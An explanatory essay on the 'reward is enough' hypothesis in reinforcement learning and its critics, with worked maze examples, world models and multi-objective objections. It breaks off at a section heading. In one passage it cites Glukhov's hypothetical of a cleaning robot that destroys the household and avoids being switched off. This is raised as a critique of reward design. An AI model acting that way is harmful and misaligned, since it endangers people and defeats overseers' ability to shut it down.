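# The reward-is-enough hypothesis and its critics

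## Reward, world models and self-supervised prediction

The reward-is-enough hypothesis, proposed by Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) in *Reward is enough*, holds that perception, knowledge, planning and the other abilities of an intelligent agent can be understood as serving a single end, the maximization of reward. The hypothesis uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. Some critics hold that an agent has to get much of its knowledge of the world from a different kind of training, self-supervised prediction. The two kinds of training change a neural network in different ways.

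### Agent, environment and reward

The robot has a camera that shows what is directly ahead, and it can roll forward or turn. Reinforcement learning models this as a loop. At each time step, the agent (the robot) receives an observation (the camera image) and selects an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a reward, which is a single number. In this maze, the reward is 1 for the step that takes the robot through the exit and 0 for every other step. Researchers call this reward sparse because it is the same at almost every step.

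Silver and colleagues define the agent as only the part of a system that makes decisions. Everything outside it, including its body, belongs to the environment. A robot's wheels and camera are therefore part of the environment, and the agent is the program that chooses the next action from the history of images and actions.

Since most steps in the maze earn nothing, the agent needs a longer view than the next reward. Its objective is the expected return, where the return from step $t$ is

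$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, in which a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17, so discounting favours the shorter route. Without discounting, the maze robot would collect a return of 1 on every run that ended at the exit, however long it took, and training would not favour faster runs. The discount factor also determines how far ahead the agent looks. The survey calculates that $\gamma = 0.95$ with steps of a tenth of a second corresponds to looking about two seconds ahead. At $\gamma = 0$, only the last step before the exit would carry any return.

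The rest of the discussion mainly uses two functions. The policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. The value function, $V(s)$, is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent follows its policy. A corridor cell next to the exit may have a high value even if entering it gives no reward. The agent receives rewards directly from the environment but has to estimate values from experience.

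A robot with one forward camera cannot always tell what state it is in. An image of a door could come from many places in the maze, and the robot may need to act differently in each; the survey's term for this is perceptual aliasing. The robot therefore needs memory, an internal state that it updates after every action and image. It can do this in two steps, by predicting the next internal state and then correcting the prediction when the new image arrives. To keep the arithmetic short, the examples below assume that the robot already knows which cell it is in.

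### How reward changes a network's weights

Let the policy be a neural network. The image and the memory go in, a probability for each action comes out, and a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights $\theta$, determines what the network computes in between. Nobody tells the network which action was correct. Policy-gradient methods get round this by letting the robot run and then making each action it took more probable, in proportion to the return that followed. If $J(\theta)$ is the expected return from the start of the maze, the formula is

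$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

The last factor is the direction to move the weights to make the action taken, $a_t$, more probable in state $s_t$. The return $G_t$ sets how far to move, and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over many runs. The factor $\gamma^t$ gives later decisions less weight, though many implementations omit it. After each run, the algorithm moves the weights a small distance in the direction estimated from that run.

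Suppose the robot starts at a junction, cell A. Cells B and C lie ahead, followed by the exit, and a dead end lies to the left. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, and a single weight $x$ controls the choice at A, where the probability of going ahead is $1/(1+e^{-x})$. The weight starts at 0, so this probability is 0.5. The robot happens to go ahead, passes B and C, and leaves the maze on its third step, so the return from A is $0.9^2 \times 1 = 0.81$. The gradient of the log-probability at $x = 0$ is 0.5. With a step size of 1, the weight moves to $0.81 \times 0.5 = 0.405$, and the probability of going ahead rises to 0.60. If the robot had turned left and run out of time in the dead end, the return and the update would both have been 0.

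The formula therefore leaves every weight unchanged until the robot first reaches the exit by chance. After a successful run, the update reinforces every action that came before the exit, including a pointless spin on the spot, so only the average over many runs separates useful actions from accidental ones. A common remedy is to subtract a baseline from the return, usually the estimated value of the state. If the estimate for A is 0.4, a successful run now counts as +0.41 and a run into the dead end as −0.4, so failed runs also change the weights. Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the average gradient, and it can make individual updates much less noisy.

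In a real robot, many layers of weights connect the camera to the choice of action at junction A, and the gradient passes back through all of them. The first layers turn pixels into features such as edges. If a feature helps distinguish junction A from a similar junction elsewhere, strengthening it makes the right action more probable at A, so the update will tend to strengthen it. A reward at the exit can therefore, at least in principle, train a network to extract useful visual features from pixels.

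### Bootstrapping

The method just described waits for the run to end and then uses the return that actually occurred. Learning from complete returns goes by the name of Monte Carlo learning. A robotics textbook, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), presents it alongside temporal-difference learning as the two foundational paradigms of the field. Temporal-difference learning does not wait. After every step it adjusts the value estimate for the cell the robot has just left:

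$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\big[\,r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\,\big]$$

The term in brackets is the temporal-difference error. It is the difference between the old estimate and a slightly better-informed one, which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the cell the robot has just entered. The agent is training a prediction on its own later prediction, which is called bootstrapping.

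Every estimate starts at 0, the step size $\alpha$ is 0.5, and $\gamma$ is still 0.9. If the robot always takes the path from A through B and C to the exit, the estimates change as follows.

| | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After run 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| After run 2 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| After run 3 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| After very many runs | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

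On the first run, only the step out of C gives a reward, so only V(C) changes, moving halfway from 0 to 1. On the second run, the step from B to C still gives no reward, but V(B) rises because V(C) is now 0.50, which makes B's target $0.9 \times 0.50 = 0.45$. On the third run, V(A) rises too, so the effect of the exit reward has spread back one cell per run.

A Monte Carlo learner would have raised all three estimates after the first run, to 0.41, 0.45 and 0.50, so one-step bootstrapping starts out slower in this case. Bootstrapping helps when the robot reaches a familiar place by a new route. Suppose that after run 3 it enters B from a side corridor, D. The estimate for D moves at once towards $0.9 \times 0.45 = 0.41$, even if the battery dies before the robot gets to the exit, whereas a Monte Carlo learner would record that run as a zero. But if the estimate for B is too high, it will push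 the estimate for D too high as well. Many practical algorithms compromise by counting real rewards for several steps and using an estimate for the rest.

The temporal-difference error can also replace the return in the policy-gradient formula. Researchers call this arrangement actor–critic, with the policy as the actor and the value function as the critic. When the robot next rolls from A to B, the error is $0.9 \times 0.45 - 0.10$, or about 0.30, and the probability of going ahead at A rises immediately, two steps before any reward arrives. A rare reward thus yields a learning signal at many steps. If every estimate starts at 0, however, every error stays 0 until the first reward, so there is no learning signal before then.

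### World models and planning

The methods so far are model-free, meaning that their updates don't train the robot to predict what its camera would show after a left turn at A. A network might still learn such information as a by-product of learning to act well. A model-based method explicitly trains the robot to predict the effects of its actions in the maze.

A world model is information inside an agent that can be used to predict the consequences of its actions. *False Prophets* (2026), a paper on the security of agents that rely on world models, credits David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber with introducing them as a compressed representation of an environment that captures its spatial structure and how it changes over time. The model predicts the state that would result from a possible action, given the history so far. Model-free reinforcement learning was in practice limited to fairly simple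 policy networks, so Ha and Schmidhuber used a larger model to represent the environment and reserved reinforcement learning, which depends on reward, for a small controller on top of it.

An agent can use such a model to plan, choosing an action by evaluating the predicted consequences of several candidates. At A, a planning robot would predict that rolling ahead leads to B and turning left leads to the dead end. It would then compare $0.9 \times 0.90 = 0.81$ with 0 and go ahead. In a larger maze, it could extend the comparison over many steps. *Reinforcement Learning* notes that an agent with a complete model could in principle compute the best policy, but that when it observes only part of the world, the exact calculation requires an impractical amount of computation, so designers use approximations.

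An agent can have a world model without planning in this sense. After its first successful run, the robot could store the three transitions and, without moving, replay them and apply the temporal-difference update to each repeatedly until the estimates settled at 0.81, 0.90 and 1.00. It would then be using the model only during training, and would follow its policy when choosing an action.

A model-free robot is also easy to mistake for a planner, since with good value estimates it heads straight from A to the exit. It doesn't compare predicted futures as it moves, because its estimates already contain the result of looking ahead. Walling off C can reveal the difference. The model-free robot will keep steering for C until new experience lowers its old estimates. A planner will also steer for C until its model includes the wall, but it can then compare the remaining routes immediately.

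### Learning to predict the next image

Self-supervised prediction trains a network to predict parts of its own data, without reward or human labels. The best-known case is the language model, which learns to predict the next word of a text. The maze robot can do something similar with its camera. The designer adds a second output to the network, a decoder, which takes the internal state and the chosen action and produces a guess $\hat{o}_{t+1}$ at the next image. One step later the camera delivers the real image $o_{t+1}$, and the training objective becomes

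$$L = L_{\text{reward}} + \lambda\,\lVert \hat{o}_{t+1} - o_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

The first term is the reward-based training objective from the previous pages, written as a quantity to minimize. The second is the squared pixel-by-pixel difference between the two images, weighted by $\lambda$. An extra term like this is called an auxiliary loss. Its gradient passes back through the same early layers as the reward gradient. A wall grows larger in the image as the robot rolls towards it, and a side passage comes into view after a turn. The network predicts such changes better if its early layers represent walls, openings and distances. It gets this prediction error at every step, even in a dead end, and the error compares whole images, whereas the reward is a single number.

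Model-free reinforcement learning has long used auxiliary prediction. *ECHO* (2026) cites earlier work that trained agents to predict pixels, rewards, future observations or the network's own internal states, to improve their representations when feedback is sparse. *ECHO* applies this idea to language-model agents that type commands into a computer terminal. An auxiliary loss trains the agent to predict the terminal's text output, which is already in the transcript, and the method needs neither a separate model of the terminal nor any simulation when the agent acts. Similarly, predicting the next image may give the maze robot a world model, but it does not make the robot a planner, and the designer could discard the decoder after training.

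Predicting every pixel wastes effort on details that have no bearing on the route, such as a flickering lamp. Some recent systems therefore predict an embedding, a list of numbers that the network computes as a summary of the next image. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) describes one such system, NE-Dreamer, which learns its world model this way and has no image decoder. *False Prophets* explains that a model that predicts embeddings can drop unpredictable surface detail and keep what matters for planning. However, designers have to prevent the network from giving every image the same embedding, because it would then predict perfectly while representing nothing.

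If trained on the image loss alone, the robot might predict every corridor accurately but be no more likely to seek the exit than the dead end. McGill University lecture slides on the 2021 paper, also titled *Reward is Enough*, object that unsupervised learning, which includes self-supervised prediction, supplies no goal for choosing actions. The slides add that the world may be too complex to model in full without the focus that goals provide.

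The dispute is over whether perception, world knowledge and planning come from the reward at the exit, with the value estimates that carry it back to earlier steps, or from predicting the next image. A robot that trains on both signals ends up with one set of weights. If it then recognizes junctions, anticipates what lies round a corner and compares routes, we can't tell from the weights which signal produced those abilities. Silver and colleagues leave the method open, so an agent may maximize reward directly, by adjusting its policy, or indirectly, through subgoals that include representation learning, value prediction, model-learning and planning.

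## What the 2021 paper claims and what "enough" can mean

In the maze, the designer sets a reward for reaching the exit and then has to find a way to train the robot to get there. The 2021 paper is mostly about the reward. It contains a hypothesis about why intelligent agents have their abilities, and a separate conjecture about how an agent could acquire them.

### The hypothesis and the learning conjecture

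Silver and colleagues propose that the intelligence of any agent acting in an environment, and each of its associated abilities, "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". An ability subserves a goal if it helps the agent achieve that goal. A squirrel's memory, for instance, subserves eating because it lets the squirrel find the nuts it buried. Silver and colleagues take intelligence to be a flexible ability to achieve goals, citing the computer scientist John McCarthy, who defined it as the computational part of that ability.

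*Reward is enough* (2021) defines reward as a single number at each time step, which a reply, *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), confirms from the paper's definitions. The reward-is-enough hypothesis is about the abilities an agent develops while it pursues some particular reward. It differs from the older reward hypothesis, which is about what a reward can express and equates every goal with maximizing an expected sum of such numbers. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts the older hypothesis among the field's dogmas.

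The learning conjecture is that powerful reinforcement learning agents in complex environments "will in practice give rise to sophisticated expressions of intelligence". If it is correct, the authors write, it offers a complete pathway to artificial general intelligence, a machine with something like the breadth of human abilities. They give no theoretical guarantee of sample efficiency, the ability to learn from little experience. How quickly and how far abilities develop will depend on the environment, the learning algorithm and the assumptions built into the algorithm. They also accept that someone could construct artificial environments in which learning fails.

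So the hypothesis could be true even if the conjecture is false. Perhaps a robot could keep a kitchen perfectly clean only if it understood speech, but no robot would learn to understand speech by trial and error in a practical amount of time.

### From one reward to many abilities

The argument for the hypothesis begins with the complexity of the world. Silver and colleagues often write that an environment "demands" an ability, meaning that an agent needs it to collect high reward there. They give the example of a squirrel whose reward is satiation, or negative hunger. To stay fed, the squirrel has to tell good nuts from bad, collect the good ones, plan where to cache them, remember the locations and bluff other animals about them. Even picking up a nut takes skill, because nuts vary in size and shape, leaves or snow may cover them, and the squirrel's own body changes with age and injury.

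If the environment requires these abilities, any behaviour that maximizes the reward must exhibit them, so the agent doesn't need a separate goal for language or memory. "Reward is enough" illustrates this step with a kitchen robot whose reward measures cleanliness, as judged by occasional human inspection. The robot needs perception to recognize dirty utensils through clutter and glare, and memory to know where the utensils are. It also needs language to predict future messes from what people are saying, and social intelligence to encourage young children to make less mess.

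A further premise is that the choice of reward matters little. Suppose an agent receives +1 each time it collects a round pebble. To collect many, it may need to classify pebbles, travel to beaches, understand how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help, quarry and shape new pebbles, and eventually build a pebble-collecting corporation. Silver and colleagues infer that many different rewards could lead to similar abilities. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, points out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already discussed a variant of the idea, in which a machine maximizes the number of paperclips.

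These examples are plausible stories rather than demonstrations, and the authors themselves say only that the squirrel and the robot "must presumably" have the abilities in question. To see what a demonstration would require, let $J_r(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$. The demand claim for an ability $A$ is that, above some level of return $c$,

$$J_r(\pi) \ge c \;\Rightarrow\; \pi \text{ exhibits } A$$

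"Reward is enough" states the claim for behaviour that maximizes reward, so its $c$ is the highest return an agent could achieve. Real agents in a complicated world will fall short of that, so it matters in practice how far $c$ can drop before the implication fails. If a pebble collector could get nine tenths of all attainable pebbles by patiently sweeping one beach, it would need language only for the last tenth. But even a mediocre collector might need to talk to people if sweeping the beach yielded only a millionth of the pebbles. The paper does not estimate $c$ for any ability.

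Glukhov also objects to the kitchen example because the robot could maximize cleanliness by destroying the utensils, pets, children and parents that make the mess. A designer would have to impose constraints to prevent this, and Glukhov argues that the human intelligence behind those constraints accounts for some of what Silver and colleagues credit to reward. This is a good reason not to build a robot that maximizes only cleanliness, but it is less damaging to the demand claim. Destroying a household would not require getting along with the children, but it would require perception and motor control, and probably some social intelligence to avoid being switched off.

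### Perception, knowledge, language and general intelligence

Researchers have usually given each ability its own goal. For perception, the usual goal is to minimize errors on labelled examples. Silver and colleagues think that reward accounts for aspects of perception that this goal leaves out. How much danger an animal faces when it fails to recognize a crocodile depends on whether it is walking or swimming. Checking for a predator takes time and energy. Perception also often involves action, as when a person identifies something in a pocket by moving their fingertips over it.

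Glukhov objects that perception involves trade-offs that a single reward cannot settle. A web-building spider has poor eyesight and an excellent sense of vibration. Better eyesight might bring it more food, but eyes take resources to maintain, and Glukhov argues that the resources used and the benefit gained have no common unit. Silver and colleagues could answer that hunger already provides one, because an eye that uses more energy than it brings in leaves the spider hungrier.

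"Reward is enough" defines knowledge broadly, as any information internal to the agent, and divides it into innate and learned. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it could learn about lions, so some of its knowledge has to be innate. But an early human might have been born in the Arctic or in Africa, hunted or farmed, or gone blind or deaf. No brain could hold the knowledge for every possible life, so in a rich environment an agent has to learn what its own life requires. The argument for generalization is similar. A fruit-eating animal that comes across a new tree every day must apply what it learned from other trees.

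"Reward is enough" acknowledges the success of models that learn to predict text, but questions whether such training covers everything people do with words. A salesperson learns to choose words that sell, a miner needs to talk about the stability of rocks, and a farmer needs to talk about the fertility of soil. People also have to find words for situations that no existing text covers, such as a new disease. The paper therefore treats an utterance as an action that brings reward by influencing other agents. For example, an agent that understands a warning avoids harm, and one that can negotiate may get more food.

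Researchers sometimes measure general intelligence by testing an agent in many environments with many goals. Silver and colleagues suggest that one reward in one environment may be enough if the environment is rich. An animal that pursues food or reproduction over a lifetime has to achieve many different subgoals along the way, such as foraging, fighting and fleeing. Alexander (2021) points out in *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?* that they did not consider the ability to design reinforcement learning agents. If humans can do this, an artificial general intelligence should be able to do it too. Alexander asks whether any environment would give an agent an incentive to learn this ability.

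In each of these cases, "Reward is enough" describes how an ability could increase an agent's reward. It doesn't show that an agent without the ability would do badly, or that a learner would acquire it.

### AlphaZero as evidence

"Reward is enough" uses AlphaZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi, as its main practical example. The program's reward was 0 until the final step of a game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had divided Go into openings, shape, tactics and endgames, given each part its own objective, and found it very hard to combine the parts. AlphaZero's only objective was to win. It found new opening sequences, used surprising shapes, coordinated local battles across the board and played safe when it was ahead. In chess, the same algorithm acquired different abilities, including attention to king safety and piece mobility. Silver and colleagues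 also cite agents that learned Atari games from the score, and robot arms that learned to regrasp objects from a reward for successful grips. They concede that all these environments are far narrower than the natural world.

Roitblat (2021), in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, lists what AlphaZero's designers gave it: the rules, a representation of the game as a tree of possible moves, a method for searching the tree, and a network that assigned a probability to each move from a given board position. AlphaZero never had to learn that players take turns or that they may not throw the board on the floor. Roitblat argues that reward would have to work without this help to be enough.

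Roitblat's objection is sound if AlphaZero is supposed to show that reward can do everything. AlphaZero started with the rules and a way to search ahead, which gave it a perfect world model, so its success can't show that reward teaches one. Silver and colleagues make a more modest claim about Go, that a single objective yielded many specialized abilities "in a simple environment". Roitblat's list doesn't undermine that claim, because it contains no separate objective for openings or endgames.

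### Prediction, imitation and stored data

Silver and colleagues also consider whether something other than reward could be enough. They rule out prediction alone because, as in the maze, it gives an agent no way to choose its actions. Supervised learning from human data can train a system to imitate human actions, but they object that this would not equip it to pursue non-human goals in non-human environments, and that it may never go beyond the behaviour in the data to find a creative solution.

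"Reward is enough" makes a similar point about offline learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed data set without acting. A large record of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to contain the behaviour needed to build a nut harvester. An agent may generalize from the record, but only imperfectly in a complex environment, and the data it most needs may be very unlikely to appear there. An agent that acts for itself can test what it believes, fill the most pressing gaps in its knowledge and try things that nobody has recorded.

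These arguments show at most that the alternatives are not enough on their own. The objection to prediction would not apply to an agent that learned almost everything by prediction and used reward only to choose its actions. Ha and Schmidhuber's agent, with its large world model and small reward-trained controller, had roughly this design. The objection to imitation also depends on how much one requires of the system. A system that could do only what humans already do would still have perception, language and planning.

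### Four readings of "enough"

Reward might be enough to explain why abilities exist. *Reward is enough* clearly asserts this explanatory reading, since it is the hypothesis itself. A specialized goal, such as telling crocodiles from logs, describes what an ability does. Reward explains why an animal has the ability, which is that it helps the animal avoid being eaten. Sutton defended this reading in a conversation with the psychologist Stephen Hanson, published as AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021). When Hanson asked why the paper did not discuss how agents build models, Sutton replied, "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution." He compared this with the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between three levels, which are what a system computes and why, the algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that run the algorithm. Sutton placed reinforcement learning at the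 first level, which he thought artificial intelligence had neglected.

The demand claim is stronger, because an ability can help an agent gain reward without being necessary for it. A squirrel that hid its nuts well enough might not need to bluff. "Reward is enough" asserts the demand claim too, stating that in sufficiently complex environments, behaviour that maximizes reward "must necessarily exhibit those abilities".

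The third candidate is the learning conjecture, that trial and error will in practice produce the abilities. "Reward is enough" explicitly presents it as a conjecture, and the paper's disclaimer about sample efficiency applies to it.

"Enough" could also mean that reward is the only training signal an agent needs. "Reward is enough" does not assert this sole-signal reading, though some of its wording invites it. The abstract contrasts the hypothesis with the view that each ability needs its own problem formulation, "based on other signals or objectives". But the paper later considers whether the reward signal is too "impoverished" for efficient learning, and says that an agent may use other signals from its experience to help it maximize reward. The agent can bootstrap, plan with predictions of its observations, or learn by watching other agents. By this standard, the maze robot that learns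 to predict its next camera image is still a reward maximizer, provided that the predictions help it reach the exit.

Sutton said much the same to Hanson: "You need a model in order to get a reward." In 2025 Sutton and Silver published a paper on what they call the Era of Experience, and The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that the paper's vision centres on world models. The McGill lecture slides on the 2021 paper describe it as a thought experiment about whether reward could be a single problem formulation and suggest "Interaction + Goals are enough" as a better title. Readers would have been less likely to mistake that title for a claim about training signals.

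### Circularity and vagueness

Roitblat finds the thesis circular. Silver and colleagues understand intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success at goals by reward, and then explain intelligence as the result of maximizing reward. Roitblat compares them to the medical student in Molière's play who says that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Sutton nearly conceded the point when he told Hanson that anything with a general computational ability to maximize reward is intelligent "almost by definition".

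"Reward is enough" contains a partial reply. It grants that one can induce any behaviour with a reward chosen for that behaviour, such as a reward for each correctly identified object. In terms of the demand claim, this means that for every ability, some reward requires it, which is trivial. The paper makes the much stronger claim that a single simple reward in a rich world can require most or all of the abilities, and that many different rewards would do. This claim is not true by definition, since whether a pebble collector needs language, for example, depends on facts about pebbles, beaches and people.

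Offering a definition isn't necessarily a fault either. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, follows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that a definition of a vague term is more or less satisfactory rather than right or wrong. Carnap's criteria were similarity to ordinary usage, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Chen uses them to compare six definitions of intelligence, including reward optimization, and prefers an account that combines the ability to predict with the ability to benefit from predictions. On this approach, a definition in terms of reward has to be justified by the testable claims it leads to.

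Roitblat's charge of vagueness is harder to answer. The learning conjecture applies to "powerful" agents in "complex" environments, but "Reward is enough" doesn't define either word precisely enough to check whether a given experiment qualifies. If an agent fails to learn language, a defender can always say that its environment was too simple. According to the McGill slides, most environments used in reinforcement learning research are not nearly rich enough. That may be correct, but it also gives defenders an excuse for most failures in advance.

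Roitblat also objects that "Reward is enough" argues from mere consistency, in that it observes an ability, describes a problem that the ability solves, and treats the fit as support. Voltaire's Dr. Pangloss reasons the same way when he says that noses exist to hold up spectacles. The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made this criticism of evolutionary explanations, using the example of the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the roughly triangular spaces where two arches meet. The spandrels are richly decorated, but the architect did not choose arches to make room for the decoration. An ability might likewise start as a by-product of something else and become useful later. The squirrel example doesn't rule this out. The objection applies to the explanatory reading, which concerns why an ability exists, but not to the demand claim, because an agent can need an ability whatever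 its origin.

Finally, Roitblat argues that reward selects among alternatives but can't create them. A mouse thrown into a cave, for example, does not learn to fly and use sonar. But Sutton told Hanson that evolution selects only for reproduction and AlphaZero was rewarded only for winning, yet both led to enormous complexity. The two positions are compatible. A learner can combine small movements into sequences that no designer listed, and reward can then favour the useful ones, but something still has to generate the sequences. The maze robot's weights, for example, did not change until it happened to reach the exit.

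### Evolution and a single lifetime

The squirrel example mixes processes that work on very different timescales. Evolution selects for reproductive success over many generations, while a squirrel learns within one lifetime, partly from signals that involve the brain chemical dopamine. In *Reward Is Not Enough*, Byrnes (2021) uses this difference to argue that the hypothesis is trivial if reward means evolutionary fitness, since everyone already knows that evolution produced perception and language. If reward means one signal within a lifetime, Byrnes argues, the hypothesis is mostly false of animals, because brains also learn by self-supervised prediction, use several separate reward signals and contain circuits that genes fix in advance.

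Byrnes illustrates the second half with a young bird learning to sing. The brain area that controls the song should receive more reward when the song sounds better. The area that decides whether to practise or look for food should receive more reward for practising when the song sounds worse, because a bad singer has more to gain from practice. One signal can't do both, so the two areas evolved to receive different ones. In principle, a bird that looked far enough ahead could practise now for the sake of better songs later, but Byrnes doubts that a bird could think anything so complicated, or that genes could specify a reward for it. The example therefore concerns what is feasible for a brain, and it counts against the sole-signal reading much more than against the demand claim. Byrnes also argues for separate signals on the grounds that a brain that trained its perception on reward would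 be prone to wishful thinking.

Silver and colleagues distinguish the two timescales only in their closing discussion and a footnote, and Byrnes complains that they did not separate them clearly. They suggest that fitness may explain the brain a baby is born with, and that learning from an intrinsic reward may explain how it develops into an adult's. Their squirrel example lists hunger, pain, survival time and reproductive success as possible rewards without saying which of them guides learning. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) offers a cleaner division. It treats persisting long enough to replicate as an organism's terminal goal, and everything that helps, such as keeping a steady temperature, as an instrumental goal. Hunger would be instrumental under this scheme.

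The evolutionary half of the dilemma may be less trivial than Byrnes thinks. It is trivial that fitness can lead to intelligence, but it doesn't follow that fitness in a rich world requires it. Glukhov notes that plants, which live in the same world as squirrels, are the most successful organisms on Earth by biomass, with bacteria a distant second. Silver and colleagues could reply that they count an agent's body as part of its environment, so an oak and a squirrel have different environments by their definition. That reply works for a squirrel during its life, when its body is given, but it is much less convincing for evolution, which shapes bodies as well as brains and could have kept producing plants.

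The same split exists in machines. Reward can drive an outer search that keeps whichever programs score best, or it can train a single program while it runs. Byrnes expects advanced AI to include the second kind of reinforcement learning, along with components that reward does not train directly, such as self-supervised prediction. He anticipates the reply that such a system is just a more sophisticated kind of reinforcement learning, but says he did not get that impression from the paper. The paper's answer about the impoverished signal supports the reply. It also brings the paper's position close to his, since in both, the agent is expected to learn from reward and from prediction.

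### The charge of behaviourism

Behaviourism was the school of psychology that explained behaviour by an organism's history of stimuli, responses and reinforcement. Glukhov regards the 2021 hypothesis as a narrower version of it, with stimuli renamed as states, responses as actions, and reinforcement and punishment as reward. B. F. Skinner, the best-known radical behaviourist, held that people who speak to one another cooperate better and benefit from what others have learned. Glukhov finds the same reasoning in Silver and colleagues' account of language.

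"Reward is enough" distinguishes reinforcement learning from behaviourism on the grounds that the agent can construct and use an internal state. Glukhov answers that even radical behaviourists never denied internal states. They held that an organism's history and genes explain its behaviour, and that its inner psychology is secondary. Sutton gave a fuller defence in the Hanson conversation, though he admitted that he had not studied the controversy carefully. He said that reinforcement learning researchers spend their time on what happens inside the agent: value functions, policies and the algorithms that build them.

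That defence is right about the field, but less obviously right about the hypothesis. *Reward is Enough* describes the hypothesis as "agnostic to the nature of the agent", and the hypothesis concerns behaviour that exhibits abilities. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) treats it as an open question whether reward can induce the right kinds of cognition as well as the right behaviour.

If the hypothesis resembles behaviourism, that counts against it only if behaviourism's faults carry over. The linguist Noam Chomsky criticized Skinner for assuming a past reward behind every remark. In Roitblat's retelling, someone looking at a painting might say "Dutch" or "hideous", or suggest lunch, and Skinner could not identify the reward that produced any of these remarks. This problem largely disappears for an artificial agent, because its designer writes down the reward before training starts,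 but it remains for animals and people. Sutton told Hanson that "we don't know what our rewards are" and that they probably include an intrinsic motivation to understand the world. If understanding is itself a reward, it isn't surprising that reward maximizers acquire knowledge, and the hypothesis explains rather little about why they do.

Glukhov's examples from economics have the same problem. The typical innovator can expect little or no financial gain, and many criminals would earn more over a lifetime in legal work. Both groups count against the hypothesis if reward means money. A defender can count a sense of calling as part of the innovator's reward, but Glukhov argues that this makes it impossible to identify exactly what the innovator is maximizing.

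### What would count against each reading

The explanatory reading can be tested in artificial agents, because their reward is known. Suppose an agent acquires an ability during training, and an experimenter removes that ability and finds that the agent's return does not fall in any training situation. The ability would then be a spandrel, and reward would not explain it in the way the hypothesis requires. One such case would count against the claim that reward explains all abilities, but not against the claim that it explains most of them. The same test in animals requires a measure of reward that does not depend on the behaviour that reward is supposed to explain.

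A single clear case could refute the demand claim for a given reward, environment and ability. The agent would have to collect about as much reward as the best known agents in that environment while failing an independent test of the ability. For example, a pebble-collecting agent that outperformed all others by sweeping beaches but could not understand language would show that the pebble reward does not demand language in that environment. For the test to be fair, both sides would have to agree beforehand that the environment was rich enough, so that a defender of the claim could not later dismiss the result by calling the environment too simple.

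One could test the sole-signal reading by training two agents with the same architecture and the same amount of experience, the first on reward alone and the second on reward plus a prediction loss. If only the second agent acquired some ability, and more experience did not help the first, reward would not be enough as a training signal in that setting. This result would not contradict anything Silver and colleagues assert.

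No single failure can refute the learning conjecture, because a more powerful agent, or one in a richer environment, might succeed. Evidence against it would have to build up over many cases in which agents stopped improving without gaining abilities that would have raised their reward, even as they were given more computation, more experience and more complex environments. Glukhov claims that an agent trained to maximize a single reward could never reinvent block codes, the efficient error-correcting codes used in data storage, because they are inventions and not improvements on something that already existed. If such an agent did reinvent them, that would support the conjecture.

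Silver and Sutton, who co-wrote the paper, are now working on agents that learn from their own experience. Silver founded Ineffable Intelligence. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that the company is valued at $5 billion and aims to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. Sutton co-founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* describes their goal as agents that learn continuously from their own experience rather than from people. If either company's agents acquired language or social intelligence without human data, that would support the learning conjecture in a way that AlphaZero could not.

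## Whether a single number can express an agent's goals

In a footnote, Silver and colleagues warn against confusing their hypothesis with the reward hypothesis, which Sutton put forward in 2004. Sutton's hypothesis is that a reward can express any goal, whereas theirs is about the abilities an agent needs to collect whatever reward it has. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) points out that the two are related. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and every goal is a reward to maximize, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence. Critics have therefore attacked the 2021 paper by arguing that one number can't express everything an intelligent agent pursues.

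### The argument for several rewards

Peter Vamplew and eleven co-authors make this argument at length in *Scalar reward is not enough*. They propose that an agent should receive a vector of rewards, with a separate number for each objective. A self-driving car, for example, has separate objectives of saving time, saving energy and not harming people. Silver and colleagues had written that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and his co-authors reply that a weighted sum misses some of the best trade-offs, and that some priorities can't be written as a single number at all.

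Vamplew and his co-authors argue that even if evolution selects only for reproduction, the animals it produces have many drives. Pain calls for an immediate response, whereas hunger can wait for hours or days. For salt alone, animals have detectors in the mouth, the gut and the blood. Vamplew and his co-authors also find no plausible single reward signal in the brain. Dopamine signals a prediction error, the difference between expected and actual reward, rather than the reward itself. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region that seems to assign values to options, values food more when an animal is hungry and drink more when it is thirsty. They accept that this region may use something like a common currency, but object that the relative values it assigns keep changing. Hamidi and Deacon, in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, add a 2024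 finding that individual dopamine neurons encode errors about different features rather than one uniform signal.

### Food and water

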